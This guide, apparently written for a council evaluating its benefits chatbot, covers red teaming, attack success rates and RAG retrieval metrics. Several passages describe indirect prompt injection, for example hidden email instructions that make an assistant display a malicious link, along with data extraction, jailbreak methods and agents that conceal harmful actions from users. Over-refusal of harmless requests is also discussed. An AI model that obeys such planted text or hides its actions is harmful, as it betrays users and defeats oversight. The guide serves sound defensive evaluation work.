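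Programs can try many more combinations of wording, language and topic than people can. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual work as slow, expensive and liable to miss some types of attack. But a large number of attempts doesn't guarantee variety, as the questions about being invisible showed. Perez and colleagues also compared their generated questions with ones people were paid to write to provoke a chatbot. They found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. The program was better at finding polite questions that led to offensive replies, and ordinary users are more likely to ask questions of this kind.

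People may still be better at finding something new. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated methods generally did better on challenges that rewarded systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that needed creativity. Models have improved a great deal since, so this advantage may have shrunk.

The council could sensibly start with human testers, use a program to produce variations on the attacks that worked, and have officers check the most serious results. Microsoft works in a similar way. Its free tool, PyRIT, generates prompts, runs attacks and scores replies, but Microsoft's staff still decide which risks matter. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that automation should help testers develop their skills, since someone has to recognise new kinds of failure.

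### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Real attackers also tend to prefer simple methods, which take fewer resources and don't require access to a model's internals. The council can therefore learn a lot from testers who know benefits but can't program.

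The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation that a test of the model alone would have missed, the red team used manipulated prompts to discover internal functions, then to produce a script that ran them and extracted private data.

Harms such as bias proved harder to measure than security faults. To look for gender stereotypes in an image generator, the team wrote descriptions of people at work without stating their gender. Because a single picture of a male boss would not have proved bias, they ran each description 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

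Microsoft has since sought more outside help. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announces funding for 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can join its exercises. The company argues that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise the work now needs.

### What to probe in the council's assistant

To check for wrong eligibility advice, testers ask questions the way residents would. They leave out the son's income, state a wrong rule confidently, or press for a yes or no. They also change the facts halfway through a conversation to see whether the assistant keeps using the old ones. A benefit officer decides whether each answer could cost someone money. Asking for a missing fact or referring the resident to staff counts as correct, as in the council's own test questions.

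**Disclosure of personal data.** An assistant that answers from public guidance doesn't need claimants' files, so testers should confirm that it can't access them. Personal details could still reach it through a badly redacted case study or the log of another conversation. The council can add a fictional claimant to a test copy of its documents and have testers pose as a landlord or relative to try to extract that claimant's details. Testers should also check every phone number the assistant gives out, because Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot sometimes presented real people's and hospitals' numbers as its own.

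**Instructions hidden in documents.** The model can't reliably distinguish the council's instructions, which it should obey, from the retrieved passages, which it should only read. Someone who gets text into the document collection may therefore be able to control the answers, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails someone whose AI assistant summarises messages. The email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to display a malicious link. Microsoft's team has used such attacks in several operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data.

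The council wrote most of its own documents, which makes the attack harder, but its collection might also include a charity's leaflet, a landlord's web page or responses to a public consultation. Testers should list every route by which outside text can enter. They can then add a harmless instruction to a test copy of a document, ask about the document's subject and see whether the assistant follows the instruction. They need to check the logs to confirm that the retriever returned the passage, since the attack may have failed only because the model never received it.

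Cleaning the input and training the model better reduce this risk but don't remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, and that a model given private information could reveal it. The council should therefore limit the possible damage. It can require officers to approve each new document, deny the assistant access to claim files, and allow the web page to show only links to approved sites.

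### Disagreement over what counts as red teaming

The council learns very little when a supplier says it has red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues compared six well-known exercises and 104 research papers in 2024 and found no agreement on the purpose of red teaming, who should do it, which methods to use or what to report. Some crowdworkers had less than an hour, while two developers described six or seven months of testing. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them safer. They still saw some value in the exercises, since each of the six had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

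Interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) suggest confusion about what red teaming means. Staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as a simulated attack to find technical risks, while several other participants emphasised harmful content.

Sinha and colleagues reply that AI red teams should adopt the established methods of computer security. Three of the five people who wrote the 2024 critique, including Feffer, also signed this reply. The reply draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the exercise, and none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. Opponents argue that AI differs too much from other software and that the wrong structure would hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether or not it involves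 AI. This argument is convincing for attacks that use hidden instructions or steal data, but less so for bad advice to an honest resident, because there is no attacker to imitate.

Another reply is that exercises don't all need to be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes its strictest demands only when people compare success rates. A council looking for faults to fix can use any method that finds them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) agrees that the field lacks a coherent theory, but identifies a common aim of covering as many of a system's possible harms as is practical.

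Formal standards for AI red teaming are still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, registered as a project in April 2025, will define terms and give guidance on planning and running AI red teaming. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned document in its *Artificial intelligence* project entry. A related draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, covers systems that answer text prompts with text and includes red teaming among its methods. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Testing of AI. Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) is already available, but it gives general guidance on choosing tests according to risk.

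The council can use practical guides in the meantime. *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, sets out eight phases from planning to repair. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes four stages and the method's limits. Microsoft reports in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it is working with NIST on more reproducible methods.

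The council can't use any of these guides to compare two suppliers' past exercises directly, but it can ask each supplier which version it tested, who the testers were, how long they had, what instructions they followed and which harms they left out. If neither supplier tested for instructions hidden in documents, for example, the council's own testers should begin there.

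## What red-team results measure

The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts, or of targets attempted, that a judge counts as successful. A target is one harmful result that testers try to get, such as a claimant's address. Suppose the council's testers make 15 attempts at each of 20 targets and succeed six times, on four different targets. The rate is 2% if the council counts attempts (6 of 300) and 20% if it counts targets (4 of 20). A supplier that advertises a rate of 2% may have calculated it either way.

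The rate also depends on which targets the testers choose, how many attempts they get, how skilled they are and what they count as a success.

### Counts from a large public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held with government institutes and AI companies. Participants tried to control AI agents through indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside text). An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. The website hid the models' names so that participants couldn't pick a model by its reputation.

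Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

All 13 models failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts, but participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, and participants beat it in all 37 scenarios. Suppliers have since released newer models, but a model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still have a high rate per target.

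The rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that real attackers often lack. Participants also chose where to spend their effort, and a small number of skilled people probably strongly influenced the results.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on a target has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

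1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). This chance is higher than 1% only because the attacker tries more often, since the system is equally weak in both cases.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 2, a small, old model. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something it would normally refuse, but the researchers only repeated 50 harmful requests word for word. None of the requests succeeded when asked once, but when they were asked 100 times, a language model acting as judge counted a success for half of them. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

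The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. Suppose the council has 100 targets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, testers who make 100 attempts at each target will succeed at least once on about 63 of them. If attempts on one target always succeed and attempts on the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the testers will succeed on only one target however many attempts they make. The council should therefore record the results for each target separately.

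### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the council's testers make 300 attempts to extract a fictional claimant's details, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, the council looks for the p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such exercises would have produced a success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same result.

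If the true success rate is at the 1% upper bound, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Despite the council's clean result, a patient attacker could therefore still have a better than even chance of defeating the assistant in an afternoon.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. In practice they rarely are, because testers reword the same idea, copy one another and build on attempts that nearly worked. In the competition, one participant contributed 63 almost identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

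If the council's 300 attempts were 30 ideas worded ten ways each, and all ten wordings of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the council would have only 30 independent results. The upper bound would rise from 1% to 9.5%. The right bound is probably between the two, but the council can't estimate how strongly the attempts are related because every attempt failed. It can report both figures and record how many distinct ideas the testers tried.

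The same caution applies to the 508 attempts to misuse GOV.UK Chat that its safeguards stopped during the pilots. The upper bound would be 0.6% if all 508 were independent, but about 6% if they came from 50 people who each repeated one idea.

### What counts as a success

Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained no refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". But a reply without such a phrase can still be useless to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after failing to reproduce a published result in which GPT-4 had appeared to give bomb-making instructions. The full replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

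They proposed a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

A refusal gets zero, and so does a reply with nothing specific or convincing in it. The researchers compared this judge and several others with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high on average, almost half the scale, while the new judge's scores were only 0.01 too high. They also found that the attacks best at overcoming refusals tended to make the model's answers worse, so a lenient judge is most misleading about the attacks that look strongest.

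Nguyen and colleagues tested a family of attacks that translate a request into a less widely used language. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies reviewed by the researchers had just translated the request back into English. The study used only three small models, and nobody had checked the language model's judgments against people's ratings in this setting, but small errors can't explain a 93-point gap.

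The council can avoid much of this trouble by choosing targets that a program can check. If the fictional claimant in the test documents has an unusual address, a program can search every reply for it. A benefit officer still has to judge whether advice is harmful.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Studies of jailbreaks make a mistake similar to comparing the share of patients alive after two years on one drug with the share alive after three years on another.

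In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%. The researchers collected 392 replies per prompt for the new method and counted a success if any reply passed, but they collected only one reply per prompt for the older method. With 392 replies, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply would count as a success 98% of the time. The new method may still have been better, but these two figures can't establish that.

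The targets can also be poor measures of harm. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. A model that answers the others will get a high attack success rate even though its answers are harmless.

As with benchmark answers, a judge whose errors differ between two systems can distort the comparison. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems each fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

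When a model joins a competition can also affect its rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier competition held in March and April 2025, warns that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its rate. Participants already had weeks to learn what worked by then.

To compare two assistants, the council should give the same testers the same targets and the same time with each, and have half of them start with one assistant and half with the other. It could also measure how much effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Cost is easier to relate to a real threat than a percentage, since a teenager looking for amusement will give up long before a fraudster does.

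### Attackers who adapt

Rerunning a stored set of attacks takes little effort and makes results easier to compare, but it understates the risk from an attacker who can change tactics. Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, or write filters that recognise them, without fixing the underlying weakness. The attack success rate then falls, even though a new attack would work as well as before.

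Dziemian and colleagues tried a sample of the competition's successful attacks on every model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only those attacks would have reported a success rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5, even though people had beaten it in 13 scenarios. The sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

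An attacker can gain by switching between known methods. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them on GPT-4o, and the best single method had an average score of 0.74. Choosing the best method for each request raised the average to 0.95. A real attacker can do this by trying one method after another, but a test that reports each method separately will miss the gain.

Defences that block every attack in a fixed set can also fail quickly. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks got past defences whose developers had reported attack success rates of 0%. In the competition, successful attacks against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

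The council's regression tests are a fixed set of this kind. To measure how well the assistant resists an attacker who adapts, the council needs testers who know the defences and have time to work around them.

### Refusing harmless requests

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to the council. The council therefore also needs to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. It can start with the harmless questions in its regression set, such as "What happens if I forgot to declare my savings?"

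Suppose the engineers tighten a filter, and the council tests both versions with 200 attacks and 200 harmless questions that resemble them:

| | Attacks that succeed | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old filter** | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| **New filter** | 4 (2%) | 60 (30%) |

The new filter is five times as good if judged only by attacks. But if a month's messages included 50 attacks and 300 harmless questions of the kind in the test, it would stop about four more attacks and turn away about 84 more residents. That might be worthwhile if each successful attack revealed someone's address, but not if it produced a silly poem.

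Some safety test suites already cover both errors. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous. A supplier that quotes only the first kind of score leaves out how often its model refuses safe requests. The council should ask for both rates from the same version with the same settings, because a supplier could otherwise quote attack results from a strict filter and refusal results from a loose one.

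### How AILuminate differs from a red-team exercise

AILuminate is a set of safety benchmarks from the non-profit MLCommons. Its general safety test sends a model prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of specially trained models grades the replies. Each language has about 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test.

Each test is one message and one reply, without the follow-up attempts a red-teamer would make. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the assumed user as "naive or moderately knowledgeable", with malicious or vulnerable intent. That description reasonably fits many people who might misuse a chatbot, but not a determined expert. The benchmark also tests a general chat system, so it can't reveal faults in the council's documents or retriever.

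MLCommons' web pages give different version numbers for its general safety test. The benchmark page lists it as Safety v1.0, alongside an attack test, Jailbreak v0.5, which is still a draft. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the general test v1.1. That was the number of a February 2025 update that added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). A buyer should ask which version, language and date a supplier's grade refers to.

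MLCommons grades a system "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as a reference system, and "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its replies are violating. On the scale MLCommons shows with its jailbreak results, a "Good" system can give violating replies up to 23.1% of the time.

Jailbreak v0.5 applies known attacks to the prompts and measures how far a system's safety falls. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than in the ordinary test, and none got better than "Good". The other four kept their grades, though MLCommons reports that their underlying scores also fell. These results are useful evidence that an ordinary safety grade overstates how well a system will resist attack, but the council can't use them to choose a supplier because MLCommons has withheld the systems' names. *AILuminate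 Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, uses attacks that are already public, so the results also have the weakness of any fixed set.

### What a clean result supports

Before relying on a red-team test that found no faults, the council should check that its testers could have found one. It can give them a copy of the assistant with a known weakness, such as a filter switched off, without telling them what has changed. If they find nothing wrong with that copy either, their failure to break the real version is only weak evidence that it is safe.

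If the testers find the planted weakness, the council can make a limited claim about the real one: "Six testers spent two days trying to extract a fictional claimant's details from version 3 of the assistant. They made 300 attempts based on 30 ideas, and a program checked every reply and found none of the details. For attempts like these, the success rate is probably below 1% if the attempts were independent, and below about 10% if each idea counts only once." The council should publish the same version's over-refusal rate beside this claim.

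## Measuring whether the right passages were retrieved

An answer may be wrong because the retriever missed the right passage or because the model didn't use it, so the council scores its retriever separately from the answers. Databricks' *Assess performance*, a software company's guide to testing RAG applications, recommends collecting both kinds of score, because an application can answer badly despite retrieving the right passages, or answer well without them.

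*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) scored only the search, but *Beyond Top-K* (2026) traced failures through whole systems on 51 questions about a document. One of these systems used dense retrieval, which compares lists of numbers, as the council's retriever does. In 13 cases the evidence never reached that system's model, in 11 the model refused a question it could have answered, and in 14 it gave an answer without proper support. A better search would directly fix only the 13 cases of missing evidence.

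### Five scores for one search

The council's retriever returns five passages for the question "My son has moved back in, does my housing benefit change?" The collection holds three relevant passages, all from a guide called "Other adults in your home". The five returned include two of these but not the one on exemptions.

| Rank | Passage | Relevant? | Precision so far | Credit in nDCG |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
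| 1 | How another adult affects your benefit | Yes | 1/1 | 1 |
| 2 | Moving to a new address | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | Telling us that someone has moved in | Yes | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Council tax discounts | No | 2/4 | 0 |
| 5 | How to appeal | No | 2/5 | 0 |

Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. With k = 5, it is 2/5, or 0.40. Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages in the collection that appear in the top k. With k = 5, it is 2/3, or 0.67. The council can calculate precision by reading only the passages the retriever returned, but to calculate recall it also has to know how many relevant passages the retriever missed.

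Neither score changes if the same five passages come back in a different order. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. Here it is 1, and it would be 0.5 if the passage on moving house had come first. Later passages don't affect it, so it best suits questions that a single passage can answer.

RAG testing tools often report context precision, which is higher when relevant passages come near the top. Ragas' *Context Precision* gives a formula equivalent to:

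context precision = sum of the precision at each relevant passage's rank / number of relevant passages retrieved

For the council's search, context precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Because the formula divides by the number of relevant passages the retriever found, the ones it missed don't lower the score. If the top passage had been the only relevant one returned, context precision would have been 1, even though recall would have been 0.33.

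The name can also be misleading. Ragas's "ID-based" context precision is ordinary precision, so the same search would score 0.40. Another variant, context utilization, compares each passage with the system's own answer, so if the assistant wrongly wrote about moving house, the passage on changing address could count as useful.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which dates from 2002, gives each passage a credit that shrinks with its rank:

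credit = relevance/log2(rank + 1)

The credits add up to 1.5. A perfect search would have put all three relevant passages at the top, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. Dividing 1.5 by 2.13 gives an nDCG of 0.70. This example grades relevance as 1 or 0, but testers can use finer grades, such as 2 for a passage that answers the question and 1 for one that only helps.

Discounts for rank make sense when a person reads down a list and may stop early, but a language model receives all the passages together. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were of a kind that tends to make a model attempt an answer, although the standard retrieval scores were identical. Newer models may be less affected by such passages.

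The council should give most weight to recall, with k set to the number of passages the model receives, because the model can't use a passage it never gets. Precision shows how much irrelevant text comes with the useful passages.

### Making the relevance labels

Someone has to label which passages are relevant to each question. With 400 questions and 2,000 passages, the officers would have 800,000 pairs to judge. Instead, testers usually run several retrievers, collect the top results from each, and have people or a language model judge only those. They treat every other passage as irrelevant to the question, even though nobody has checked.

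Missing labels can hide an improvement. Suppose three relevant passages are labelled, and a fourth, in a leaflet for landlords, is not. The old retriever finds two of the labelled passages, and a new one finds the same two plus the one in the leaflet. Their true recalls are 0.50 and 0.75, but measured against the labelled passages, both are 0.67.

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in seven sets of test questions from two widely used benchmarks. The original labels marked 6,976 passages as relevant. By combining the results of 25 retrievers, they found another 29,824. These unlabelled passages made up 17.1% of a retriever's top ten on average, ranging from 6.5% to 22.3%, and more advanced retrievers generally had more of them. Adding the missing labels changed the rank of 20 of the 25 retrievers.

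The same researchers compared ways of labeling relevance on 700 pairs that experts had judged. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on relevant passages and on irrelevant ones. Majority votes of three crowdworkers scored 93.8%. A single language model scored 73.9%, because it accepted about half of the irrelevant passages as relevant. When two copies of that model argued opposite sides, the labels they agreed on scored 95.2%, and people would judge the 3.5% of pairs on which they disagreed.

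The council's officers could label the results themselves or check a sample of a model's labels. The results should come from at least two kinds of search, such as one that matches words and one that matches meanings. Whenever the officers try a new retriever, they need to label any unlabelled passages among its top results.

### Documents, passages and words

The same search can get very different scores depending on whether the council counts documents, passages or words. All three relevant passages come from one guide, which the retriever found, so document recall is 1. It found two of the three passages, so passage recall is 0.67. If those two passages have 100 words each and the missing one has 300, the retriever found 200 of 500 relevant words, and word recall is 0.40.

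*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* converts passage results into document results before scoring them, which makes it easier to compare systems that split documents differently. But in the council's case, document recall would not show that the exemptions were missing.

Comparing systems on the same number of passages can mislead when the passages differ in length. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared their own question-answering system for Korean policy reports with LightRAG. In the first five sources, MARO found 48% of the labelled evidence and LightRAG found 15%. Across all the sources returned, LightRAG was slightly ahead, at 59% to 56%, but it had returned nearly six times as much text. When the researchers limited each system to 3,000 characters, MARO found 52% and LightRAG 29%. Giving each system the same text limit is a fairer comparison when the model can accept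 only a limited amount of text.

Splitting documents into pieces can also lose an answer before any search begins. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split texts and discarded very short leftovers. With pieces of 80 tokens (words or parts of words), 23 of 500 questions lost their answer, compared with 3 with pieces of 140. Many engineers overlap the pieces as a precaution, but Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit.

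Retrieving more passages raises recall but can make answers worse. When Muthyam went from three passages to five, the share of questions for which a passage from the right source was retrieved rose from 78% to 83%, but exactly correct answers fell from 48% to 37%. The model was small and could read only 512 tokens, so it may have lost the end of some longer inputs. Bennani used a larger model and saw quality fall beyond about 2,500 tokens. The council should try several numbers of passages with the model it plans to use.

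If the council later splits its documents differently, labels attached to the old passages will not match the new ones. The officers can avoid relabelling everything by marking the relevant sentences in the original documents.

### Context recall from a reference answer

Context recall avoids passage labels by starting from the reference answer that the officers have already written. A language model breaks this answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages. Ragas' *Context Recall* defines the score as:

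context recall = claims in the reference answer that the context supports / all claims in the reference answer

The officers' answer about the son makes three claims: the payment could fall, the amount depends on the son's income, and the resident should report the change. The two relevant passages retrieved support all three, so context recall is 1 even though the passages omit the exemptions, because the officers' answer omits them too. If the officers add a claim that some residents are exempt, context recall falls to 0.75.

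The judge can also give credit for information that comes from its training data rather than the retrieved passages. In an example on the Ragas page, the reference answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The score is 1, although the passage doesn't mention the tower.

The council can test for this by giving the judge passages that belong to a different question. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) ran a similar check on models that judged whether passages contained an answer. Two medium-sized models wrongly accepted 0% and 4% of the mismatched sets, while four smaller ones accepted 7% to 31%. A judge that often fails this check will make the retriever look better than it is.

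### Questions the documents can't answer

Some residents will ask about things the council's documents don't cover, such as when their landlord will next raise the rent. Recall can't be calculated for these questions because there are no relevant passages to find. A retriever that always returns five passages will return five irrelevant ones, and the model may base an answer on them. The resident should instead get a reply that the guidance doesn't cover the question, with a suggestion of whom to contact.

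Joren, Zhang and colleagues found in *Sufficient Context* (2024) that adding retrieved text made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Part of that fall is desirable, since some of the documents contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Those models are now old, so the council needs to test its own models.

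The test set should include unanswerable questions that sound like ordinary ones, and the officers should search the documents by hand before marking a question as unanswerable. They also need to count refusals of answerable questions. In the study by Khoeurn and colleagues, a simple RAG system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. In about half of those mistaken refusals, the retriever had found at least one labelled passage.

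MARO had the opposite problem. It never clearly refused to answer an unanswerable question. Its replies usually noted a gap and then gave related information that didn't answer the question. The researchers counted refusals, hedges and answers separately, because a hedge is neither a clear refusal nor a confident answer. For the council, a reply that notes that the guidance doesn't cover the question and then quotes a rule for a different benefit should not count as a pass.

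A refusal is harder to score when the documents contain the answer but the retriever may have missed it. If the answer is missing from the context, the model is right to refuse, even though the system as a whole has failed the resident. Some testers assume the answer is missing whenever the context has no labelled passage. Kochergin and Konovalov found that 28% of such contexts still contained the answer with the weakest of four retrievers, and 72% with the strongest. A test that makes this assumption would often count a refusal as correct when the model should have answered.

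Language models made those judgments, but another result supports them. With three of the retrievers, a small model correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions whose contexts were judged to contain the answer, but only 1% of the same questions when given no documents. On a second benchmark, where people had labelled the passages, the share of these contexts that contained the answer rose from 23% with weak retrievers to about 40% with strong ones. The officers should therefore read the retrieved passages before marking a refusal as correct.

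### Locating the fault

To trace a failure, the council looks at the retrieval score for that question, whether the answer is correct, and how far the context supports the answer (its faithfulness). Averages can't show the cause, because if a system has 80% recall and 80% correct answers, the missed passages and wrong answers might occur on the same questions or on different ones.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of those answers came from training data, and others were probably lucky guesses. A high retrieval score also doesn't prove that the passages are up to date.

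The table gives the most likely explanation for each result. The council can check it by supplying the correct passages by hand and asking the question again several times. If the answers become reliably correct, the fault was in the search or the documents.

| Retrieval score | Answer | Likeliest explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Correct and faithful | No fault found | Whether the documents are current |
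| High | Wrong and unfaithful | The model ignored or misread the passages | Instructions, amount of context, choice of model |
| High | Wrong but faithful | A passage is out of date, or the answer leaves out a condition | Documents, then instructions |
| High | Refusal | The system is too cautious | Refusal instructions and filters |
| Low | Correct and faithful | The retriever found a relevant passage that has no label | Labels and reference answer |
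| Low | Correct but unfaithful | The model used its training data or guessed | Search |
| Low | Wrong but faithful | The model relied on the wrong passages | Search and document splitting |
| Low | Wrong and unfaithful | The retriever missed the passage and the model filled the gap | Search, then refusal instructions |
| Low | Refusal | The retriever missed the passage | Search and document splitting |
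| None, because the question is unanswerable | Refusal | The system behaved correctly | Whether the council should write the missing guidance |
| None, because the question is unanswerable | Any other answer | The model answered without evidence | Refusal instructions |

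## How RAGAs scores an answer without a reference

The council has reference answers only for the questions its officers wrote. Its engineers also want to score answers to other questions, such as those that testers type, each time they change the search or the prompt. RAGAs (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment, also written Ragas) is a method and free software library for scoring answers without a reference.

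Es, James and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ragas* that people building a RAG system need to tune the retriever, the model and the prompt, but usually have no reference answers. Existing evaluation methods didn't suit this work. Some testers measured how well a model predicted a reference text, but this requires word probabilities that closed models like GPT-4 didn't provide. Others used questions with very short answers, but such questions may not resemble what users ask.

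RAGAs uses a language model to compare the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. The original version had three scores: faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. Es and colleagues call such scores proxies for correctness, because none measures it directly.

For the question about the son who has moved back in, the retriever returned five passages containing 12 sentences in total. The assistant replies: "Your son counts as a non-dependant, so your housing benefit could go down. The amount depends on his income. You need to tell us that he has moved in, and you have one month to do so."

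### Faithfulness

To calculate faithfulness, RAGAs gives a language model the question and the answer, and asks it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. In a second prompt, it gives the model the retrieved passages and the statements, and asks whether the passages support each statement. The model must explain its decision briefly before answering yes or no.

| Statement | Supported by the passages? |
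|---|---|
| The son counts as a non-dependant | Yes |
| The resident's housing benefit could go down | Yes |
| The amount depends on the son's income | Yes |
| The resident needs to tell the council that the son has moved in | Yes |
| The resident has one month to do so | No |

The score is the supported share:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

The score here is 4/5, or 0.80. The one-month deadline might be right, since the model could have learned it in training, but nobody can confirm it from the passages.

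The faithfulness score depends on how the model splits the answer into statements. In an example from Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the answer is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879", but the context gives 14 March. Splitting the answer into a place and a date gives one supported statement out of two, or 0.50. The score would be 0.67 if the model also separated the day from the year, and 0 if it left the sentence whole. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) splits a claim that Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879 into separate statements about the country, the city and the year, so one mistake about the place counts twice.

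Splitting an answer into statements can also change its meaning. "If your son is over 18, your benefit could go down" might become "Your benefit could go down", which drops the condition. The council should read the statements from a sample of answers before it trusts the scores.

Every statement has the same weight, so a wrong deadline that costs a resident money counts no more than a harmless definition. A longer answer can also score higher with the same errors. If the assistant added five more supported statements, its score would rise to 0.90 with the unsupported deadline still there. The council should therefore also report the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported statement.

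An outdated document can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Suppose the deduction has risen from £20 to £25 a week, but the retriever returns last year's leaflet. An answer that consists only of "The deduction is £20 a week" scores 1.0, while the same answer with the correct figure of £25 scores 0.

### Answer relevance

Answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question. The language model sees only the answer and writes questions that it could be answering. Embedding software, like the software in the council's retriever, then turns the real question and each generated question into lists of numbers. RAGAs compares the lists using cosine similarity:

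cosine similarity = (a · b)/(|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

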